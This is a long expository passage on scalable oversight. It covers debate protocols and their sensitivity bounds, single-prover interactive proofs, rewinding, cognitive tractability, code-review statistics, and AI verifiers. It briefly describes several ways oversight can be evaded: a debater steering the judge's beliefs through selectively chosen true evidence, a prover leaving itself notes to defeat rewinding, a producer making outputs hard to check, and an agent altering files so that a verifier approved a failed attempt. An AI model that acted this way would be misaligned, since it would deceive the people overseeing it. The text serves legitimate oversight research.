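The measure of sensitivity is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A set of sub-claims is critical if the conclusion would change were Alice wrong about exactly those sub-claims. ρ is the smallest possible total weight when each sub-claim has a weight of zero or more and the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. For a two-thirds majority among many papers, a critical set must contain at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those Alice counts in support, so ρ = 4. For a majority of 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 is a critical set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

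Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong sub-claims form a critical set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are wrong, so obfuscation no longer helps Alice.

A whole debate goes as follows, with a limit on ρ that everyone knows in advance:

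1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. She loses if these values don't lead to her answer under the agreed rule, such as a majority vote.
3. Bob computes ρ from her values with a linear program. If it is over the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim as above, and they return to step 2 with that sub-claim.
5. After D rounds a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

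D is the debate depth, the number of times Alice splits a claim before somebody judges one. If her original answer is wrong, the debate reaches a wrong sub-claim at the end with probability at least 1/ρ^D. With 99 sub-claims per split and three rounds, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom, but when ρ = 4 a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. This table shows how the numbers grow:

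| Debate depth D | All sub-claims, 99^D | ρ^D for ρ = 50 | ρ^D for ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50 | 4 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 125,000 | 64 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 312.5 million | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ | about 10¹⁷ | about a million |

A 1-in-64 chance of catching a false answer is too low, so the debaters repeat the debate. About 293 repetitions raise the chance to 99%. At ten minutes per human judgement, this takes about 49 hours, compared with 78 working years for all 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues need O(ρ^D log n) repetitions to make the chance of a miss smaller than any chosen power of 1/n.

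### What the bound assumes

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and find a split with low ρ at each step. If the only argument available at some step is a bare majority, she loses even though she is right. Bob must understand the argument's structure well enough to compute ρ. Computing ρ is easy for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule the linear program may have nearly 2^q constraints.

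The human judgements at the bottom must also be reliable, because one lost debate is enough to reject the answer. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a true sub-claim one time in a hundred, independently each time. An honest Alice would then have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates. Counting her losses instead of rejecting after the first would help, but a 1% error rate is not far below the 1-in-64 rate at which the protocol is guaranteed to catch a false answer, so telling the two rates apart would take many more debates.

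Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can use many fewer than ρ^D oracle queries if it treats human judgement as a black box and every sub-claim at the bottom of the tree involves a different question. In their proof, Bob is honest, works with the judge and sees the whole tree. However they choose m oracle queries, there is some set of human answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were different, and the chance that any of the queries touches this set is at most m/ρ^D. With ρ = 4 and D = 3, ten queries have at most a 16% chance. Being right 99% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, takes at least 63 queries.

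Both conditions matter. If all 99 sub-claims involved the same question, one answer would settle them all. If people's judgements followed a pattern that a protocol could exploit, ρ^D might not be a barrier either. But Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to "read the code" of human judgement.

The lower bound includes Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it does not always limit human effort. If Bob can predict human judgements accurately, he can go through all 970,299 sub-claims himself and ask a person about a single disputed one, as in doubly-efficient debate. A computer can go through every sub-claim at a depth of three, but not at a depth of ten, where there are 9 × 10¹⁹.

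With ρ and D as parameters, the number of judgements grows more slowly with n than FPT requires, because it depends on n only through log n. But D usually grows with the argument. An argument with N sub-claims at the bottom has depth log N/log q, so ρ^D is a power of N. For q = 99, it is about N^0.30 when ρ = 4 and N^0.85 when ρ = 50. The exponent depends on ρ, as in XP. A checker can avoid this by fixing both D and ρ in advance. The protocol enforces these limits, so Alice has to find an argument that fits them. This gives the checker more control than with Vertex Cover, where the writer of a report decides how many contradictions it contains.

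At the opposite extreme, a formal proof is valid only if every line is, so ρ equals the number of lines and sampling would be nearly useless. If one line in the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were wrong, a random sample of 10,000 lines would miss it more than 99.9% of the time. Lean's kernel has to check every line, which is feasible because no line needs human judgement.

### Interactive proofs with a single prover

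Debate needs an honest debater as capable as the dishonest one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this requirement unrealistic, and there is a risk that it fails if both debaters come from the same training run. An interactive proof needs only a single untrusted prover and a verifier who asks unpredictable questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE, proved around 1990, shows that this is enough to settle any question in PSPACE.

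Bottesch began the study of interactive proofs in parameterized complexity, with a verifier limited to FPT time. He proved that every problem in AW[SAT], which contains every numbered level of the W-hierarchy, has an interactive proof in which the number of rounds depends only on the parameter. He left open exactly which problems have such proofs.

The clique problem shows how the method turns logic into arithmetic. A prover claims that no ten of 5,000 sources all corroborate one another, and no short certificate is known for such a claim. The verifier has the full list of corroborations and turns it into a polynomial A(x, y) that is 1 if sources x and y corroborate each other and 0 if they don't. Multiplying A over all 45 pairs among x₁, …, x₁₀ gives 1 if the ten sources form a clique and 0 otherwise. The prover's claim is then that the sum of these products over all choices of ten sources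 is 0.

The prover sends this sum as a polynomial in x₁, with x₁ left as a variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at the 5,000 sources add up to 0, then picks a random number for x₁. The prover must now justify the polynomial's value at that number in the same way, with x₂ left as the variable, and the process repeats for each remaining variable. After ten rounds every variable has a number, and the verifier computes the last value from the list of corroborations. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than any possible count. If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree below 45,000 agree at fewer than 45,000 points, so a random number from a huge range almost certainly lands where the false polynomial differs from the true one. The prover must then send another false polynomial in the next round,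 and this continues until the verifier's own calculation exposes the error. The verifier's work is polynomial in n and k, although the prover may need around n^k steps.

The last step evaluates A at random numbers that don't correspond to sources. A computer with the complete list can do this, but a person can't answer whether source 17 corroborates a nonexistent source 8,214,553,017. So the method fails when the facts come from oracle queries, which complexity theorists describe by saying that it does not relativize. Debate does relativize, which is one reason researchers turned to it for supervising AI systems.

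### Spot checks and rewinding

No single-prover protocol can work for every computation with oracle queries, because if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To defend a false output, a prover must then misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, and about 1/ε random checks will probably find a misreported answer. For ε = 0.1, 44 checks find one with probability 99%.

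This condition is closely related to low sensitivity. Li and colleagues note that if a computation is ε-robust, ρ is at most about 1/ε. In the three-round example, at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 answers, or about 0.5%, must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so 1/ε is around 200 while ρ^D is about 64. With a single prover, the verifier needs more checks but no honest opponent. The prover, however, has to fill in all 970,299 answers, whereas Alice only expands the branches that Bob picks.

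Sampling is only part of the protocol. The verifier must also make sure that the prover asked the right questions and drew the right conclusion from the answers, without repeating the computation. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, this either takes time that grows with the computation's size and depth or relies on unproved cryptographic assumptions. (They also show that one oracle query is enough, again with cryptography, if the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put in this form, but there is no obvious way to do it with a person.)

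Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether it is prudent for oversight to rely on unproved cryptographic assumptions, citing recent AI-discovered results, including those on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, they avoid cryptography by having the verifier rewind the prover, which is possible with an AI system but not with a human witness. The verifier saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answers to one another, just as if it had written them all down before the questioning began. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover can leave itself notes in storage that the verifier does not rewind, such as a file or a website.

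After reading the circuit once, the verifier takes about n + m + 1/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the output length. This running time is the additive form of the FPT bound, with 1/ε as the parameter. The verifier makes only about 1/ε oracle queries, and these are the only steps that need people.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task from the original debate paper, classifying MNIST handwritten digits. In the original experiment, a classifier given only six pixels of an image was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two debating agents chose the pixels. The new experiment used a classifier of the same design to serve as the oracle. A circuit queried it on many random six-pixel views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit.

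As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. The votes were robust to about 31% of the answers being wrong, so around 76 random checks would have about a one in two trillion chance of all missing a false result. For the largest circuits, the verifier took an eighth as long as evaluating the circuit directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

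The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes, but not how useful it is. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images whose votes were already robust. They also note that a verifier could estimate a simple majority by looking at about 76 views, without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more than count the answers, and neither was true here.

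### Honest debaters and imperfect judges

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal protocols of this kind treat human judgements as defining what is correct. These protocols also usually assume the judge is known, but debaters in training have to learn from the judge's verdicts what it accepts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes in this setting. For any constant d, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of d·k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong.

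Experiments have not yet settled how well debate works in practice. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive findings come from settings where the judge is not allowed to see the reference material, as with the six pixels. Debaters who can quote from a hidden text help a judge who can't read it, but that doesn't show that they help a judge who can read everything and still doesn't understand it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports a difference between human and AI judges.

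Even when a reliable judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different honest arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them with this aim, and can frame and order the evidence to suit it. For instance, a system defending a true claim about one drug could select sound studies that also make a rival drug look dangerous. Each statement would be accurate and the verdict correct, but the judge could form a false belief about the rival. A small slant in each statement can add up over a long debate. In Li and colleagues' protocol, chance largely decides which sub-claim the judge sees, so Alice has less control over the selection, but she still writes every sub-claim.

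## Human judges: is feasible thinking polynomial or fixed-parameter tractable?

The theorems about debate model the judge as a polynomial-time program. Cognitive scientists often make the same assumption about people when they assess theories of the mind, and some have argued for replacing it with fixed-parameter tractability. Their dispute bears on how to model a person who checks AI output.

### Two versions of the tractable cognition thesis

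Many theories in cognitive science describe a mental capacity as a function from inputs to outputs, for example from a visual scene to a list of the objects in it. According to the tractable cognition thesis, people can only have capacities whose functions they could compute with limited time and memory. The thesis is useful for rejecting theories, but a function that meets this requirement may still have nothing to do with how people think.

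To apply the thesis, one has to define which functions are tractable. In 2001 Marcello Frixione argued for polynomial time, a standard that others had already used. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, for instance, wanted to abandon logic-based theories of everyday reasoning because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. In *Tractable Cognition* (2003), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij called the polynomial-time version the P-Cognition thesis. She proposed the FPT-Cognition thesis instead, which requires the function to be FPT for parameters that are small in practice. The parameters must be small because every problem in NP is FPT if the parameter is the length of the input. Her 2008 article *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* is now the usual reference for both versions.

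Van Rooij favours the change mainly because the polynomial-time version could lead researchers to reject a true theory. A theory might correctly describe what people do with the inputs they meet, and be NP-hard only because it also covers inputs they never meet. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) illustrates this with the travelling salesperson problem, in which the task is to find a short round trip through a set of cities. If the cities lie on a circle, the best trip goes round it. A few cities inside the circle make the problem only a little harder, and in general it is FPT in the number of cities inside the outermost ring.

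Paul Thagard's theory of how people decide what to believe is another example. Some pairs of beliefs support each other, so a person should accept both or reject both. Other pairs conflict, so the person should accept exactly one. In Thagard's theory, people satisfy as many of these constraints as possible, which is NP-hard. Van Rooij showed that the problem is FPT in the number of conflicts. A simple algorithm tries every combination of accepting and rejecting the beliefs involved in a conflict. Ten conflicts involve at most 20 beliefs, so there are at most about a million combinations. For each one, a standard network-flow method accepts or rejects the remaining beliefs so that as few supporting links as possible are broken, and it does this in polynomial time.

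### Keeping track of what others believe

Van de Pol and colleagues studied theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Many researchers suspected that nested beliefs, as in "she thinks that he thinks that I know", make this reasoning hard.

In their model, a situation is a set of possible worlds, with a record of which worlds each person considers possible. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world they consider possible. When something happens, the model lists the events that may have occurred and which of them each person considers possible. To update the situation, a computer pairs every world with every event that could happen in it.

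A classic test for young children shows how this works. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. At first there is one world, with the marble in the basket. The move is then modeled with two events. In the event that really happens, Anne moves the marble. In the other, nothing happens, and this is the only event Sally considers possible. Pairing these events with the first world gives two new worlds. The marble is in the box in the real one, but Sally considers only the other one possible, so she believes the marble is still in the basket.

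A series of u updates, each listing up to e events, can multiply the number of worlds by e^u. Ten messages that a colleague may or may not have read can produce 1,024 worlds, and fifty can produce about 10¹⁵. Once the computer has the worlds, nesting adds little work. The computer marks the worlds in which the innermost statement is true, uses these marks to find the worlds in which someone believes it, and continues outwards.

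The problem is therefore FPT with both e and u as parameters. With only u as the parameter, the bound e^u has the XP form, and with only e it is exponential in the number of updates. Van de Pol and colleagues proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete and that, among the parameters they considered, it becomes tractable only if both e and u are limited; limiting the depth of nesting doesn't help.

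Yet people seem to find nesting hard. Van de Pol and colleagues cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly from the fourth level of nesting onward, and one with conflicting results. People may lose track of who believes what even when the number of computational steps is modest. So a quantity can limit human performance without being what makes a problem intractable.

### Heuristics, worst cases and parallel brains

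A common objection is that people solve hard problems with heuristics, quick methods that usually give good answers, rather than exactly. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reply that a theory should then describe what the heuristic computes. Otherwise the theory makes conflicting predictions whenever the heuristic's answer differs from that of the function it originally proposed.

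They also argue that heuristics can't come too close to solving an NP-hard problem unless P = NP. If a fast heuristic failed on only finitely many inputs, adding a table of the correct answers for those inputs would make it a fast exact algorithm. Ten heuristics, one of which is always right, would not be enough either, because a person would still need a quick way to tell which one. Suppose a heuristic for Thagard's theory always disagreed with the best solution about at most three of 100 beliefs. A computer could then try all 166,751 ways of changing up to three beliefs and keep the one that satisfies the most constraints. The same method works for any number of beliefs, so it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

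These proofs are correct, but they rule out less than they may seem to. A heuristic can fail on infinitely many inputs that nobody encounters. It can also satisfy nearly as many constraints as the best solution while disagreeing with it about many beliefs. The argument that a theory should describe what people actually compute is more persuasive.

A researcher who objects that worst cases may never occur should likewise specify which inputs do occur and prove that the problem is tractable for them. Intuition is a poor guide to tractability. A computer can quickly decide whether a formula is satisfiable if each clause has at most two parts, but satisfying as many such clauses as possible is NP-hard. Some theorists instead suppose that evolution has equipped people with shortcuts that suit their environment. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and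 Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that evolution would have had to find those shortcuts, which is itself an intractable problem.

Brains also process information in parallel. Van Rooij calculates that a hundred parallel channels, each taking 100 steps a second, would cut a search with 2³⁰ steps from about four months to just over a day. But for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps, a hundred channels can handle inputs only about seven units longer in the same time. Even if all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could divide the search perfectly, they would add only about 36 units.

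Constants are a greater difficulty for the FPT version. At 10,000 steps a second, an algorithm with running time 2^k · n takes ten seconds for k = 10 and n = 100, but nearly three hours for k = 20. Van Rooij accepts that mathematics can provide only f, and that researchers must find out by observation how large k gets. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) treats even 2^O(k) as acceptable when k is sure to be small, but the constant hidden in that exponent matters, because 2^(3k) is already about a billion for k = 10.

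This flexibility also makes the FPT version harder to refute, because its defenders can always look for another small parameter. A useful theory must name the parameter and its limit in advance. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal that can plan a foraging trip only if there are at most five sites. With this restriction, the theory is tractable and predicts that performance will break down at six.

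### From thinking to checking

Every problem in P is FPT for any choice of parameter, so the FPT version allows people more abilities than the polynomial-time version. Neither rules out a person carefully reading a million-line program in an afternoon, so a useful model of a human checker needs the stricter condition that the number of steps *the person* performs depends mainly on the parameter k.

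Each of those steps also has to be easy enough for a person. In a 2001 review of memory experiments, Nelson Cowan estimated that adults can hold only about four items in mind when they cannot group or rehearse them. Notes and software help, but a judgement that depends on twelve facts at once is likely to be less reliable than one about whether two sources agree, even though each is a single oracle query in the theory of debate.

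*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a human reviewer whose reliability depends on effort, expertise and the mental load of each check, and it limits the number of checks to account for fatigue. In its example of checking a matrix product, five small random checks meet the required error limits, while multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort does not. The mental loads in this example are assumed, not measured. Splitting a task can also add errors, because each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, as in repeated debates.

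In 2006 the software company SmartBear published a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. But nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, and larger changes may have had fewer per line. The decline also doesn't show that the effort needed to check a change grows faster than its length. A reviewer who spends an hour on every change has half as much time per line when the change is twice as long, and could miss more defects for that reason alone.

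### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the median size of a pull request rose from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold gain, but they are less certain of the size of this effect than of its direction, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

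Review changed as follows:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that the share of reversals can look low because the total number of changes is growing. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found.

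We can't infer from these figures how the effort of a thorough check depends on length, because the thoroughness of the checks changed too. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and spread it over more code. This would happen whether the effort of a careful review were linear in length, quadratic, or dependent mainly on some other parameter.

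After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. They may have been more complex in ways that the number of lines doesn't capture. But the time includes waiting as well as reading, so this is weak evidence that the difficulty of review depends on a second parameter besides length.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. For accounts classed as "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below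 30%. These rates measure whether a review took place, so they are even weaker evidence of how much work a good review requires.

An experiment could come closer to measuring how review time grows. Researchers could plant known errors in code, separately vary its length n and a candidate parameter k, such as the number of other components a change affects, and measure how long reviewers need to find, say, 90% of the errors. If time is plotted against length with both scales logarithmic, f(k) · n^c gives parallel lines for different values of k, whereas n^k gives lines that get steeper as k rises. If machines had taken over all the work that grows with length, the lines for human time would be flat. The experiment could show which formula fits best at the lengths people actually review, but no finite experiment can prove that a problem is FPT, because the definition covers inputs of every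 length.

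## Which quantities stay small when AI output is checked

Every case so far has its own long object and its own candidate for a small parameter. The table compares them.

| What to check | What is long | Parameter | Form of the cost | Measured as small? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether k deletions remove every contradiction (Vertex Cover) | list of contradictions | k | 1.25284^k times a polynomial | no: thousands in biological data, though solvers coped | the writer |
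| Whether k sources all corroborate one another (Clique) | list of corroborations | k | n to a power that grows with k | the question fixes it | whoever asks |
| Whether a graph has an MSO property | the graph | formula length and treewidth | f · n, where f is a tower of exponentials | treewidth: yes for programs, no for social networks | whoever builds the graph |
| Whether an agent's log obeys a rule | the log | rule length | rule length times n | yes: up to 17 short rules per task | the checker |
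| What interacting components can do together | their descriptions | number of components, k | about n^k | 4 to 16 agents in experiments | the designer |
| Whether a neural network has a property | the network | number of inputs, d | n to a power that grows with d | seldom: from 5 to 150,528 in one contest | the developer |
| Whether a formal proof establishes a claim | the proof | length of the statement and its definitions | machine time for the proof plus human time for the statement | often: one line for Fermat's Last Theorem | whoever writes the statement |
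| Whether an argument holds (debate) | the tree of sub-claims | sensitivity ρ and depth D | about ρ^D · log n human judgements | not for natural arguments | the prover, within the checker's limits |
| Whether a code change is sound (human review) | the change | unknown | unknown | no | the author |

Only two rows have both a checking time that grows slowly with length and a demonstrably small parameter that the checker can keep small. They are the rules for logs and, if someone other than the prover writes the statement, formal proofs. Both require somebody to specify exactly what the output must satisfy.

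### What longer tasks do to each parameter

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes people. It updated its estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

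If task length grows tenfold a year, a parameter has to grow very slowly to remain useful. Suppose a check takes 2^k · n steps and k is proportional to the length of the task. If k is 10 this year, it will be 100 next year, and 2^k will rise from about a thousand to about 10³⁰. If k grows only with the base-2 logarithm of the length, it rises by about 3.3 a year, and 2^k grows no faster than the task.

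The best data are on the size of a change, which is growing. The median pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied grew from 35 to 61 lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take slightly more back-and-forth. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling more changes.

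The number of components is probably growing too. Between 2024 and 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study went from about 500 code repositories to over 1,000, while its code grew from about 4 to 6.5 million lines. The average repository therefore shrank from about 8,000 lines to 6,500 or fewer. We can't tell from these totals how many repositories a typical change affects, which matters more to a reviewer. Having many components can also be harmless if their interfaces are exact. Dozens of agents wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the kernel still checks one lemma at a time.

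Specifications are not always compact. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) used 100 personal-assistant tasks, such as auditing someone's subscriptions. The median run had 53 recorded events, and each task had an average of 26 success criteria, or about one for every two events. These figures don't show how the number of criteria changes with task length. But if it grows in proportion, a person who reads the criteria instead of the log reduces their reading by only a constant factor.

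There seem to be no measurements of depth or sensitivity for the arguments AI systems actually produce, so we can only calculate. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, an argument with ten times as many sub-claims needs only half a round more on average. The number of human judgements, roughly ρ^D, then doubles if ρ = 4 and grows sevenfold if ρ = 50. But ρ may not stay at 4. In its research agenda on complexity theory, the UK AI Security Institute expects most computations in practice to include at least one step where a mistake could ruin the whole result, such as spelling out what the problem means before gathering evidence. If a conclusion depends on all m steps, ρ equals m and grows with the task.

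The input dimension of language models has never been small. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) mention models that accept a million tokens or more, compared with the five inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

### Verifiers that read only what they need

Some recent AI verifiers try to make the work a check takes depend on the criteria instead of the whole log. Sauron, built by Sanayei and colleagues, keeps the log and the final files outside the language model's context and fetches short extracts from them. In one example, an assistant had to track a user's spending in February and update a report. Sauron needed two reads of the stored data to check that the user's savings goal was stored as $20,000. To check the total spent at Amazon, it compared the $1,147 in the report with the $1,832.48 in the account data that the assistant had retrieved. A separate step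 tests each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 on the 2,586 criteria and cost 23% less than the best existing verifier, which scored 0.92. F1 combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that are reported. The run cost $298, or about 12 cents per criterion. On a subset of tasks, putting the full log in the model's context improved the score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

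The savings disappeared on a benchmark whose criteria had the form "the log contains no error of this type". Sauron was more accurate than the other verifiers there but cost two to three times as much, because ruling out an error can require reading the entire log. Fetching evidence selectively helps most when a few extracts are enough to decide whether a criterion is met. The personal-assistant runs were also fairly short. To learn how the cost grows with length, researchers would have to test longer logs with the same number of criteria.

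In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn an agent's output into a graph of claims, with arrows from each claim to those that rely on it. Language models propose checks for each claim, run them and review the results, and an ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. An intermediate claim is treated as no stronger than the weakest claim it relies on. The verdict on the final result depends on a separate list of requirements, which a model derives from the task without seeing the agent's work. An agent therefore can't make its task easier by redefining it, and a correct result isn't rejected because of one faulty step in the explanation.

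Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 programming tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some failed. It ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 tasks. A verifier that used the same model to score the written record did so on 24. In a separate test, agents that received the system's objections while they worked solved 73 of 87 programming tasks, up from 63 without them. But verifying an attempt took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to produce one, and agents using the system took about ten times as long.

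The verifier also found an error in a program that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The task was to write a fast program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and the official tests checked the answer on only one random matrix of each size. After trying 4,083 arrays, the verifier found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer was wrong. Anyone can confirm the error with one small multiplication, no matter how long the search took.

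### Is checking easier than producing?

People who work on AI safety have argued about this in online forums. Sceptics point out that anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Optimists reply that a checker can send back any program whose halting isn't obvious and ask for a clearer one. The sceptics answer that a hostile producer will look for outputs that seem obviously right but aren't, and that safety often requires a property to hold for all inputs. The optimists accept that security holes are hard to find, but they expect a second AI system to point them out, after which they are usually easy to confirm.

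Part of this dispute is about what the checker receives, since checking is much easier when the checker can demand supporting evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Given the factors, the check takes one multiplication and two primality tests. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' verifier was slow partly because the agent supplied no proof, so the verifier had to work out what to check from a record of the agent's work.

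The sceptics are right that confirming individual flaws does not show that none remain. The optimists suggest sending back unclear outputs, which in effect limits a parameter. This works to the extent that a producer can't make a faulty output meet the definition of "clear".

### For and against the parameterized model

The polynomial-time model puts the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a 61-line pull request in the same class. Yet a person may find it easier to vouch for the theorem, because its statement is short and a machine checks the rest. The parameterized model explains why, and it suggests identifying the part of other checks that needs a person and keeping that part small. When a program can do the entire check quickly, as with a three-colouring, polynomial time is an adequate model and a parameter adds little.

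A serious objection is that every decidable problem is FPT for some parameter, as Witteveen (2020) shows in *Parameterized Analysis of Complexity*. If k is the number of steps that an algorithm for the problem takes on a given instance, the running time is a function of k alone, but this doesn't identify which instances are easy. So a theorem isn't enough to justify a proposed parameter. Someone should also be able to compute the parameter, or confirm a bound on it, before doing the time-consuming part of the check, and measurements on real outputs should show that it stays small as the outputs get longer.

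Witteveen found that a problem often has no optimal parameter among those that make it FPT. Clique, for example, is FPT if the parameter is the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover. Vertices outside the cover have no edges among them, so a clique can contain at most one of them. If a graph of 5,000 vertices has a cover of ten, there are about five million candidate cliques. Clique is also FPT in the largest number of edges at any vertex, but either parameter can be small when the other is large. Suppose the vertices are 5,000 sources, with an edge between two sources if one corroborates the other. If one source corroborates all the others and there are no other corroborations, the smallest cover has size 1 and the largest number of edges at a vertex is 4,999. If the sources form 2,500 separate pairs, the numbers are 2,500 and 1.

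A producer who wants to avoid scrutiny may choose outputs with a large parameter, for instance by adding contradictions to a report or making a network's neurons unstable. The remedy is to rule against the producer in such cases. In debate, Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive, and Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if its budget runs out before it reaches a verdict. Such rules also reject some good work, since a correct claim may have no argument with low sensitivity. The producer may also still influence the evidence. Sun and colleagues' verifier got six tasks wrong, and on two of them it approved a failed attempt because it had tested the result against files the agent had altered.

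Lowering one parameter can raise another. Merging ten components with 100 states each produces a single component with 10²⁰ states. Splitting a 600-line change into ten changes of 60 lines makes each one easier to read but creates up to 45 pairs that might conflict. In prover–estimator debate, splitting each claim into 100 sub-claims instead of ten cuts the rounds needed to reach a million sub-claims from six to three, but raises the factor 2^(3q) in Bob's extra work from about a billion to 10⁹⁰. Witteveen notes that Flum and Grohe's framework, one of the two standard ones for the theory, handles such trade-offs badly because it assigns each instance a single parameter value. Anyone who claims that one parameter is small should therefore also state what happened to the others.

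Checking may still be slow even when the parameter is small and nobody can manipulate it, because the factor f(k) in the running time can be enormous, as it is for MSO formulas and for explaining the decisions of a random forest.

### Two arguments that checking must fail

Sikka and Sikka argue that language models cannot verify complex work. A model reading N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs on the order of N² · d operations before it produces the next token, whatever the question. They found that one small model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt. They conclude that a model can't reliably do a task that needs more computation than the model performs, and that another model can't check the result, because checking generally takes as long as solving.

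The paper doesn't prove this last step, and one of its examples contradicts it. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ steps. To check a claimed product, a computer can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. This takes only about n² steps and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Repeating the test 20 times leaves less than one chance in a million of missing the error. Also, writing out the two matrices takes at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is already larger than n³.

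A model can confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by running a program that needs only about 20² · 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million. The program uses a standard method that builds up the best routes through smaller sets of cities. This task has been used as an example of a hard check because there are about 10¹⁷ possible routes, but the method doesn't have to try them all.

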